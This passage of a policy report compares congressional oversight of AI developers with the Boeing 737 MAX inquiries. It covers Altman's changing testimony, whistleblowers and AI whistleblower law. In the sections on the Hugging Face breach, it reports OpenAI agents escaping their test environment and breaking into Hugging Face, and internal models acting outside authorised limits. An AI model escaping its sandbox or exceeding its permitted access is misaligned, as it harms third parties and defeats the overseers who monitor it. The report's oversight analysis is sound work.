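Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, thought AI was too complicated for committee hearings alone. He and three colleagues set up private meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Fortune (2023) counted nine sessions and 165 guests between September and December. According to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023), more than 60 senators came to the opening session on September 13 to hear from about 20 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg.

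Senators could not question the guests aloud, though the Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* notes that they could submit written questions. The article quotes Elizabeth Warren saying that billionaires wanted to lobby "behind closed doors with no questions asked". She also complained that senators had to sit and listen, as Axios (2023) reported, and objected to the exclusion of the press. Hawley rejected the idea of taking wisdom from "the biggest monopolists in the world", according to Fortune (2023).

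Schumer defended the forums by saying that ordinary hearings are built around senators' questions, while the forums would let experts talk to each other and look for agreement, VentureBeat reported. This is a reasonable way to learn about an unfamiliar technology, because people who disagree can correct each other, as Marcus corrected Altman in May, and nobody has to perform for the cameras.

The main problem with the forums was that senators gave up most of their chance to ask questions and the public got no transcript. Privacy mattered less, since committee staff also question witnesses in private, but they choose the questions and keep a transcript. The agreement from the first session was also too general to commit executives to supporting any bill. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that everyone raised a hand when Schumer asked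 whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI.

Senators' interest also faded. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists only two senators besides the four hosts at the eighth session, held on December 6 to discuss catastrophic risks. Schumer asked the participants, including Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's Aleksander Mądry, to estimate the probability that AI would end in disaster. Russell said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest. Legislators would find it useful to know this about their advisers, but outsiders can't check who gave which answer without a transcript.

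In 2023, Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Commerce Committee, said the first forum was speeding up the committee's work. In 2025 she told a hearing that the committee had approved seven bills in 2024, but that they had stalled after the election.

### Altman in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, to testify at a Commerce Committee hearing about beating China in AI. Republicans had won the White House and the Senate, and Ted Cruz of Texas now chaired the committee. Altman testified with Brad Smith of Microsoft and the heads of AMD, which designs chips, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

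Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). People usually contrast this answer with his 2023 proposal, but the rest of his testimony is a fairer comparison because Cruz's question had already described the process as heavy-handed.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
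|---|---|---|
| Approval of powerful models | A new agency should license them and be able to withdraw the licence | A heavy-handed approval process would be disastrous |
| Safety standards | Government should require models to pass set tests | Industry should work out standards first, and government can adopt them later |
| Outside testing | Independent audits should be compulsory | Outside testers are a critical part of OpenAI's own process |
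| Foreign competition | The United States should lead, but rules must not let China get ahead | The whole world should use American chips and AI services |

Altman's position had clearly changed, even allowing for Cruz's wording. When Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the government's standards institute, NIST, needed to set AI standards, the other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He still told Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that self-regulation was not sufficient and that some policy was good.

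### Why the answer changed

Altman told Schatz that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". OpenAI had new experience to learn from. Altman said Europe's lengthy process delayed the company's new products there so often that "not available in the EU" had become an office joke. ChatGPT had also grown to more than 500 million weekly users, so a delay would affect many more people.

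Competition with China is a weaker explanation. Altman said the American lead was not large, but he also called DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had alarmed investors that year, "not a huge deal". And in 2023 he had supported licensing even though he told senators that a badly designed agency might let China move faster.

His earlier reasoning also casts doubt on the idea that he had simply learned more. In 2023 he wanted licences because he expected future models to be much more powerful. By 2025, as he told the committee, the models had improved a great deal, which should have strengthened the case for licensing. No senator quoted his 2023 proposal to him and asked what was wrong with it.

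The other explanation is that Altman's incentives had changed. President Trump wanted to remove barriers to AI, and Cruz had just attacked companies for supporting regulation. OpenAI wanted faster permits, more electricity and a single national rulebook in place of differing state laws, all of which required allies in government. Altman had risked little by supporting an agency in 2023, when several senators, including the Republican Graham, favoured one. A licensing requirement might also have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals, although he had asked Congress to exempt them.

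Politics probably explains most of the timing of Altman's shift away from licensing, and some of its substance. His answers suited the mood at both hearings, but he volunteered the licensing idea in 2023, and in 2025 he resisted the suggestion that no rules were needed. OpenAI's internal policy papers could help settle the question, because the political explanation would look much weaker if the company had dropped licensing before the November 2024 election.

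### Testing without approval in 2026

By June 2026 Altman was taking a middle position, urging lawmakers to reject compulsory approval before release but to give the Commerce Department more money for testing AI and scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this account to people familiar with his message. Because this was private lobbying, there is no transcript to compare with his testimony.

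Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary and would have stayed voluntary under Altman's advice. Altman now wanted the government to have much more technical ability than he had thought necessary in 2025, but he still did not want it to have the power to stop a release.

Under Altman's plan, a company could release its model even after an alarming test result. Good testers can be useful without the power to block a release. The National Transportation Safety Board is useful even though it can't ground aircraft, but aviation also has a regulator that can.

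A check shortly before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during a company's own tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the next month, during such a test. Altman then declined to testify at Hawley's September hearing, so senators could not ask him whether the breach had changed his mind about licensing.

### A promise with a deadline

Most of what executives promise at hearings is too vague to check. In 2025, Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman to have OpenAI employees work with his staff on protecting children. Altman said he would be delighted, but a single meeting would satisfy that promise. But at the same hearing, he made a promise with a date and a visible result. Ted Budd of North Carolina was worried that developers around the world would build on free Chinese models. Altman replied that OpenAI would release an open-source model "this summer"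 and that the company believed it would be the leading one.

OpenAI postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety testing, but still met the deadline. On August 5, 2025, it published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone could download, modify and use commercially.

Whether OpenAI kept the rest of the promise is less clear. It published the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, but not their training data, so many programmers would call them open-weight rather than open-source. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, rated the larger one the most capable open model from an American company but placed it behind Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Altman had said only that OpenAI believed its model would lead, so his forecast was too optimistic but he did not break a commitment.

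Altman had announced on March 31, more than five weeks before he testified, that OpenAI would publish an open model in the coming months, so the hearing did not cause the release. Budd's question prompted him to repeat the plan with a firmer date. That date may have made a longer delay more embarrassing, but OpenAI had commercial reasons to finish the model anyway. The hearing affected the schedule at most, so counting the release as a promise kept because of the hearing would overstate the Senate's influence.

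### Claims that senators could not check

Altman also made claims about OpenAI's conduct that an outsider could not easily test. He said in 2023 that before releasing any new system, the company tested it extensively and brought in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits. To check this, a committee would need the test plans, the results, the dates and any objections from staff. Nobody on the Judiciary subcommittee had evidence like the email Peter DeFazio could show Dennis Muilenburg, in which a Boeing engineer had raised the problem under discussion.

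One advantage of testimony given before an accident is that the witness can speak more freely. BP's Tony Hayward, testifying during a criminal investigation, would barely discuss the causes of the blowout. Altman answered questions for most of a three-hour hearing and left a detailed, dated statement of what he thought the law should be. That statement makes it possible to see how far his position had moved by 2025.

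Senators can also learn from what a witness avoids promising. In 2023 Altman told Hawley that OpenAI had no advertising business and would like people to use ChatGPT less, because the company was short of chips. That reason could disappear once it had more chips. When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever sell advertising, Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never," and added that he liked subscriptions. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which did not break any promise he had made.

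Senators can get firmer answers simply by submitting written questions. Altman told Ossoff he would rather send a thoughtful list of dangerous capabilities than improvise one, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked him to get back to her about a system for paying musicians. The published record lists his written responses to Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had all formally submitted questions. It lists none to Ossoff or Blackburn, so any follow-up he sent them was private.

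## What employees and former employees have told legislators

In 2023 Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI tested its models thoroughly, but the senators had no way to check. Employees can sometimes help legislators check such claims, because they know which warnings managers received and which tests a company hurried through, and some have the emails to prove it. They can also be wrong, since an engineer sees only part of a company and a former employee may have old information or a grudge. A witness's credibility depends on the job they held, what they saw for themselves, and whether documents or a later inquiry supported them.

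### Ed Pierson's warnings about the 737 factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, until he retired in August 2018. On December 11, 2019, he testified to the House Transportation Committee that the factory had fallen behind as Boeing raised production to 52 aircraft a month. He said parts arrived late, mechanics did jobs out of order, and employees worked long stretches of overtime to catch up.

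On June 9, 2018, before either crash, Pierson warned Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, by email that workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass procedures. He wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, and he recommended stopping the production line until the factory had caught up. He made the same case in person that July. By his account, he said the military had halted operations over smaller problems, and Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Dennis Muilenburg and then to Boeing's board.

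His emails are good evidence that he gave these warnings and managers received them. He had less evidence for his suggestion that conditions in the factory might have contributed to the crashes. Boeing replied that no investigating authority had found such a link. The evidence on the Lion Air crash favours Boeing, because the faulty sensor was a used replacement that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated. The Ethiopian crash is more disputed. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production, but the National Transportation Safety Board thought that something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor.

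Later evidence gives more support to Pierson's general warning about the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Renton had removed it for a repair and reinstalled it without four bolts. The Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. Pierson had described a factory where people were likely to make such mistakes, although the accident proves nothing about aircraft built in 2018.

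### Sam Salehpour and the gaps in the 787

Sam Salehpour was still a quality engineer at Boeing when he testified to the Senate's investigations subcommittee on April 17, 2024. He had worked on the 787, whose fuselage Boeing assembles from large barrel-shaped sections. Where two sections meet, workers are supposed to fill any gap wider than five thousandths of an inch with a thin spacer called a shim. Salehpour said he had found in Boeing's own production data that workers had failed to deal properly with such gaps 98.7% of the time. He also said he had seen workers assembling the 777 jump on parts to force them into alignment.

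Salehpour inferred from the data that the 787's structure would wear out early and might fail. Boeing disagreed and pointed to a fatigue test in which a 787 airframe went through 165,000 simulated flights, more than three times its expected life, without showing fatigue. The company said inspections of older aircraft in service had found no fatigue either.

Even if Salehpour is right about the gaps, they may not be dangerous, because a manufacturer may set a stricter limit than safety requires. Boeing had stopped delivering 787s for much of 2021 and 2022, partly to deal with such gaps. The fatigue test fully addresses his safety concern only if the gaps in the test airframe were as large as those in the aircraft Boeing sold.

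He also testified that managers had threatened him and moved him off the 787 after he complained. Boeing said that it prohibits retaliation. The senators could not easily determine whether Boeing had retaliated, but the FAA was already investigating his engineering claims and could demand the measurements and inspect the aircraft.

### Four AI insiders in September 2024

On September 17, 2024, Blumenthal chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing with four people who had left OpenAI, Google or Meta. No regulator could follow up on their testimony as the FAA could on Salehpour's claims.

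William Saunders, a researcher at OpenAI for three years until he resigned in February 2024, testified that for long periods the company had security weaknesses that would have let him and hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He had access to the systems he described, and his evidence would have been the easiest to check because OpenAI's security records could confirm or refute it.

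Two years later, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) gave him some support. It reported that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They argued that lax controls could let outsiders, including foreign governments, obtain sensitive information about its technology. Some concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Reuters relied on five unnamed people, and Saunders could have been one of them, so the report may not independently confirm his account.

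Saunders also told the senators that AI as capable as people might be possible in as little as three years. His work at OpenAI informed this estimate, but the senators could not have verified it from the company's files.

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board and voted to remove Altman in November 2023. She later testified that the public did not realise how seriously leading AI companies took their aim of matching human abilities, or that many insiders thought they could do it within 20 years. She was in a good position to know what insiders believed, and executives have since said much the same in public, but this does not show that the forecast is right.

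Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team until Google fired her in 2021. The company said she had broken its security rules and taken confidential documents. Mitchell had been protesting Google's treatment of her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had left a few months earlier. David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta. Both could describe how a large company treats employees who study the harm its products might do, but they spent much of their testimony on what Congress should require. Harris called voluntary self-regulation a myth. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in late 2023, after he left. That fits his argument, although Meta said it was moving most of the staff to other AI work.

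### Forecasts from people who have left

Liu reports that at the September 2026 hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that companies would put "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", with less direct human supervision. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, so he could not have seen the Hugging Face breach from the inside, and other witnesses that day knew more about it.

Kokotajlo had first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI discouraged departing staff from speaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, though he believed this could cost him nearly $2 million in shares. *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (Press Herald, 2024) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and said it had voided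 such terms.

Forecasts have had more political effect than most reports of misconduct. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of working there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His main warning was that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days, and credits it with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. The speaker of New York's City Council also asked him to testify there in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

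In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Josh Hawley wrote that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios. The researchers may know better than senators how quickly models are improving, but their warning is a forecast, and no document in Anthropic's files could establish that the figure is right. The files could show whether executives had received similar estimates and what they did about them, which would be worth asking about.

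### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The most important insider evidence about OpenAI first appeared in the *New York Times* on September 29, 2026, the day before Hawley's hearing. The newspaper reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article and calls for OpenAI's management to be replaced.

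The employees almost certainly gave the warning, because the reporters had seen the messages. OpenAI's own disclosures suggest that acting on it might have prevented the attack, but this is less certain. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said in its August report that it had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

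In October, OpenAI tested new monitoring systems on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Engineers who already know how an attack unfolded can design a monitor to catch it, so the result probably makes the new systems look better than they are. Even so, it adds to the evidence that the two employees had identified a real weakness.

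Rep. Greg Casar asked OpenAI about earlier warnings in his letter of August 10. The letter also mentioned reports that the company ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default, and asked whether this was true. OpenAI's reply of August 31 did not mention the employees' emails. Whoever wrote the reply may not have known about the emails, but the employees had sent them to top executives.

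Anthropic also left questions from Rep. Greg Casar unanswered. He had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI how often their internal models had acted outside their authorised limits. Anthropic's answer did not address this, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Without a subpoena, legislators may have to rely on an employee to find out.

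### The three researchers OpenAI fired

At the start of October, within days of the *Times* article, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, reportedly after checking their personal phones and finding Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt that had disappearing messages turned on. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that had assessed the breach for OpenAI.

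OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers replied that they had never given confidential information to anyone outside the company and did not believe their outside contacts had gone beyond the scope of their jobs. They believed OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They also warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues, according to Dent's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026).

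The three cases differ in their details, which Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sets out with two co-authors who share his support for whistleblowers:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside groups investigating the breach, so talking to outsiders was part of his work.
- Balesni had worked with executives and the board on an agreement between AI companies to keep models' reasoning understandable to people. He says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
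- Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because an IT error had left it available to her, and reported this within minutes.

If Balesni's account is accurate, OpenAI objected at least partly to who he talked to, which would undermine its explanation. But he had a strong interest in the conversation he describes, and OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation. The disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because many people use them for ordinary privacy, and they remove the best evidence of what the researchers told Greenblatt.

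OpenAI also had good reason to protect its information. The employees in the Reuters account had complained that its security was too loose, and a company that tightens security will sometimes have to discipline people who break the rules. But the timing looked bad. By Koch's account, two days before the firings OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", in which AI companies promised to work with independent outside evaluators. Other employees could reasonably conclude that speaking freely with those evaluators was risky.

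On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firings. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. No reply appears to be public. The signatories were in the minority and could not compel one.

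A good answer would include the policy OpenAI says the researchers broke, the date each of them accepted it, and examples of how it treated similar breaches by people who did not work on safety. A committee could examine that material in private. If OpenAI had overlooked the same conduct by other employees, its explanation would be hard to believe.

### What the law protects

The main aviation whistleblower statute, enacted in 2000, originally covered airlines and their contractors. After the MAX crashes, Congress extended it explicitly to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still a bill in the U.S. Senate, would create the first federal protection written for AI workers.

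| | Aviation statute | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal AI act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of airlines, manufacturers, contractors and suppliers | Employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for the most serious safety risks | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of aviation safety rules or law | Violations of SB 53, or danger from a "catastrophic" risk | Violations of federal law, or failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" |
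| Whom they can tell | Their employer or the federal government | Certain people at the company, California's attorney general or federal authorities | Certain people at the company, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

The middle row matters most for a committee that wants to hear about a danger early. Aviation law protects people who report violations, and aviation has many detailed rules. But the original MAX design complied with most of them, and an engineer who warned that it was legal but unsafe might have had trouble showing that the statute applied. AI has far fewer rules, so a law that protected only reports of violations would cover very little.

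California's AI law covers some dangers even when no rule has been broken, but only very large ones. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach did not cause harm on that scale, so an employee who had predicted it exactly might not have been protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed who was eligible. A security engineer who does not assess catastrophic risks may see a serious problem and not be protected by the new law. California's general whistleblower law protects people who testify to a public body, but mainly when they report a violation of law.

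The federal bill would suit congressional inquiries much better. It would protect people who report to any member or committee of Congress, or who testify in or assist a congressional investigation. Companies could not make employees sign these rights away. A worker who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay.

The bill also uses the same burden of proof as aviation law. A worker would have to show that their report contributed to the firing, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This could make a large difference in cases like that of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies discriminating, and outsiders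 can't tell which side is right.

The bill has important gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the phrase about failing to respond properly, because a company could cite almost any response, however weak, to claim that the employee was not protected. They also note that the bill omits violations of state AI laws and does not clearly cover people at outside testing organisations. An evaluator who told Congress that a developer had misrepresented test results might therefore have no remedy against that developer, even though METR and Redwood staff saw more of the Hugging Face evidence than any legislator did.

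The bill would probably have protected the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives, if they reasonably believed the danger was serious enough. It would have given the three researchers less protection, because the dispute is about contact with an outside safety group, and the bill doesn't cover disclosures to such groups.

Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles labour. Its sponsors include Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, who have all questioned AI executives. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chair to support the bill. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no action after the referral. In June 2026 Grassley, the Iowa Republican who leads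 the effort, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If the protections do not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, their supporters will have to introduce them again.

### How protection affects what a committee learns

Legal protection influences who is willing to talk. Salehpour testified while still employed at Boeing and could discuss recent production data. Every AI insider at the Senate's 2024 and 2026 hearings had already left the company they knew best. Former employees usually have no access to current files and may not know whether the company has fixed a problem. They can also talk more easily about the future than about their old workplace, because they can make predictions without revealing trade secrets. This may be one reason senators have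 heard many predictions about AI and few details about particular tests. Grassley argued in a 2024 letter to OpenAI that restrictive nondisclosure agreements hinder oversight and wrongly silence employees.

The two employees who had warned about monitoring spoke anonymously to the *Times*. Reporters could verify the employees' emails but could not make executives explain their replies. Committee staff could interview the employees privately, learn who else had received the emails, and write a subpoena for the right documents. The House investigation of Boeing used insiders in much this way, and one insider supplied Boeing's internal survey on undue pressure.

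Legal protection for whistleblowers has also had limits in aviation. Pierson did not go to the authorities until after he had retired, and Salehpour says managers threatened him despite the law. A right to sue compensates employees only after they have been harmed, and it won't stop colleagues from avoiding someone they regard as disloyal. Legal protection also doesn't ensure that witnesses are correct, so a committee that encourages more people to come forward will hear more mistaken claims. It will need staff who can tell a serious security flaw from an ordinary disagreement between engineers.

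Private disclosure to Congress could reduce the conflict between secrecy and safety that OpenAI cited when it fired the researchers. An employee could show committee staff an ignored warning or a failed test without publishing details that would help a competitor or an attacker. Companies would still have to trust the committee not to leak, but the Boeing inquiry is somewhat reassuring, because its members dealt with export-control restrictions before releasing documents.

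## What changed at Boeing and in offshore drilling

The first MAX crash was eight years ago and the Macondo blowout sixteen, long enough to compare both industries before and after. The law, the regulators, company leadership and daily work all changed. Congress was clearly responsible for the new aviation law, but its part in the other changes is harder to establish because Boeing and BP were also losing billions of dollars and facing prosecutors.

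### The certification law of December 2020

On September 28, 2020, twelve days after publishing the final report on the MAX, Peter DeFazio introduced a bill to reform aircraft certification. Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the Republicans who had declined to endorse the report, co-sponsored the bill. The text that reached the House floor on November 17 had sections on disclosure, limits on delegation and an expert review of manufacturers' delegated powers (Congressional Record, 2020). The House and Senate agreed on a version, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, and included it in a year-end spending law that the President signed on December 27.

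Several of its provisions, as House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) summarised them, closely match what the House inquiry had found.

| Problem the House inquiry documented | What the 2020 law does |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not give the FAA the test pilot's 10-second reaction to MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including on systems that move the flight controls without the pilot |
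| Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS | The same information must go into the manuals |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly | The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval of a critical design feature |
| Authorized representatives felt undue pressure | Supervisors who interfere face fines, and the FAA approves each new representative |
| FAA managers overruled their own specialists | Disputes go through a formal appeal, and managers must disclose any talks with executives outside it |
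| Boeing delivered aircraft with a sensor alert that did not work | Manufacturers may not seek a certificate for an aircraft that differs from its approved design |

The House committee shares credit for the changes to certification with the accident board, the Joint Authorities Technical Review and the Senate Commerce Committee, which had all pressed for them. Its own influence is clearest in the duty to disclose. Withholding a result like the 10-second reaction would now probably break the law, whereas Boeing said it had not been required to hand that result over. But the maximum penalty is only $1 million, about what Boeing had promised Southwest for each MAX if pilots needed simulator training.

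The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* notes that the law also repealed two provisions of a 2018 act that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much of the work as it could. Congress passed that act in the same month as the Lion Air crash.

The law also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding hazards, judging their severity and checking that the remedies work. Progress has been slow: the FAA finished the rule in 2024, and Boeing's system does not become compulsory until 2027. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of the expert panel that the law created, Boeing told the agency in 2009, years before the crashes, that it expected only small benefits from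 such a system. It still promised to adopt one in a 2015 settlement.

### Muilenburg's removal and the new safety bodies

Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg as chairman on October 11, 2019, before he testified to Congress, and dismissed him as chief executive on December 23. His testimony had gone badly, but Boeing had worse problems by December. The FAA had rebuked the company for pursuing an unrealistic return date for the MAX, and Boeing had just announced that it would stop building the aircraft. Airliner deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019. The board said it needed to restore confidence and repair relations with regulators and customers. The hearings probably weakened Muilenburg's position, but the grounding would have put it at risk anyway. His successor, David Calhoun, had been on the board for ten years.

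A board review from April to August 2019 led to Boeing's permanent safety committee and the new reporting lines for engineers that Muilenburg described to the House. Boeing also opened an internal reporting channel, Speak Up, that year. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and moved management of its authorized representatives away from the design engineers. In 2022 it gave the representatives an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser they could take problems to.

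Boeing made these changes without a statute requiring them. The board started its review the same month the House committee sent its first request for records, so the committee's findings can't have prompted it, although directors may have expected an investigation. The committee's evidence more plausibly prompted the 2021 move, since the committee had already published the survey in which 39% of representatives perceived undue pressure. But the FAA had been pursuing Boeing over the same problem since 2018.

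Some of the later changes are easier to attribute to court cases than to the legislative investigation. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety, and a 2021 settlement provided for the ombudsperson and a $237.5 million payment from the directors' insurers. In January 2021, Boeing also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines, to postpone a criminal fraud case over what it had told the FAA about MCAS. That agreement required Boeing to improve its compliance programme and report to the Justice Department.

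### What the expert panel found

In the 2020 law, Congress also required the FAA to convene experts to review Boeing's safety culture and its fitness to use the powers the FAA had delegated to it. The panel first met in March 2023, more than two years after the law passed. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven employee surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported 27 findings and made 53 recommendations.

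The panel found that moving the representatives away from the design engineers had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still affect representatives' pay and furlough ranking, and some representatives had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether the changes had worked, but Boeing did not provide any.

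Employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers about concerns, but the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved concerns reported this way. Managers might also have to investigate reports from employees whose pay and discipline they controlled. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses in 2022. A bonus formula is a rough guide to executives' priorities, but 4% is hard to reconcile with a policy that called safety the company's top priority.

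FAA employees told the panel about cases in which their managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's specialists without consulting them. The House committee had documented the same thing with the 787's lightning protection. The panel gave no dates for the employees' cases, so some may predate the law.

The panel relied mostly on interviews and published no figure comparable to the 39% from 2016. Some Boeing employees said that company lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The report is therefore better evidence that problems remained than of how much Boeing had improved. Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said the report made clear the need for a safety management system "with teeth".

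### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an exit the airline does not need. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), traces the accident to September 2023, when workers at Boeing's Renton factory opened the plug so that a contractor could repair rivets. Somebody closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had filled in the form that would have prompted an inspection, and none of the employees who gave evidence said they knew who had done the work.

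Boeing had known for years that its procedure for removing parts was a problem. The instructions, which Boeing had rewritten 11 times in ten years, ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases in which they applied. Employees used the new Speak Up channel to warn about the procedure, filing 35 reports between January 2019 and April 2024. Boeing began a formal assessment of the risk in June 2023 but had not finished it when the plug came off.

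The investigators also asked 15 people who worked on or supervised the 737 line about the company's safety management system, and none could say what it was. Most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work. But few workers use managers' vocabulary, and several of those interviewed did feel able to raise concerns with their bosses. Most did not consider the pressure to meet deadlines excessive. The board had planned a much larger survey of Boeing staff but abandoned it after a seven-week strike, and concluded that it could not assess the company's safety culture.

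The accident tests Boeing's claims about its culture more than the main provisions of the 2020 law. The House inquiry had concentrated on how Boeing designed the MAX and how the FAA approved it, and a duty to disclose design information does not ensure that workers reinstall bolts. Taking certification powers away from Boeing did not prevent the accident either. After the grounding, the FAA alone issued each new MAX's airworthiness certificate, which confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, so the agency was responsible for certifying the Alaska aircraft.

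NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the accident "should have been preventable" (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). The board blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 possible violations at Boeing's Renton factory but did not mention the parts-removal procedure in any of the entries.

Daily work changed faster after this accident than it had after the House report. The FAA stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production and demanded a plan to improve quality. New members of Boeing's door team must now perform each task ten times under supervision. An aircraft cannot move to the next position on the line until workers have finished key jobs, unless managers assess the risk and plan for it. The board listed these changes in June 2025 but still recommended that an independent panel review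 safety culture across Boeing.

### Calhoun's testimony

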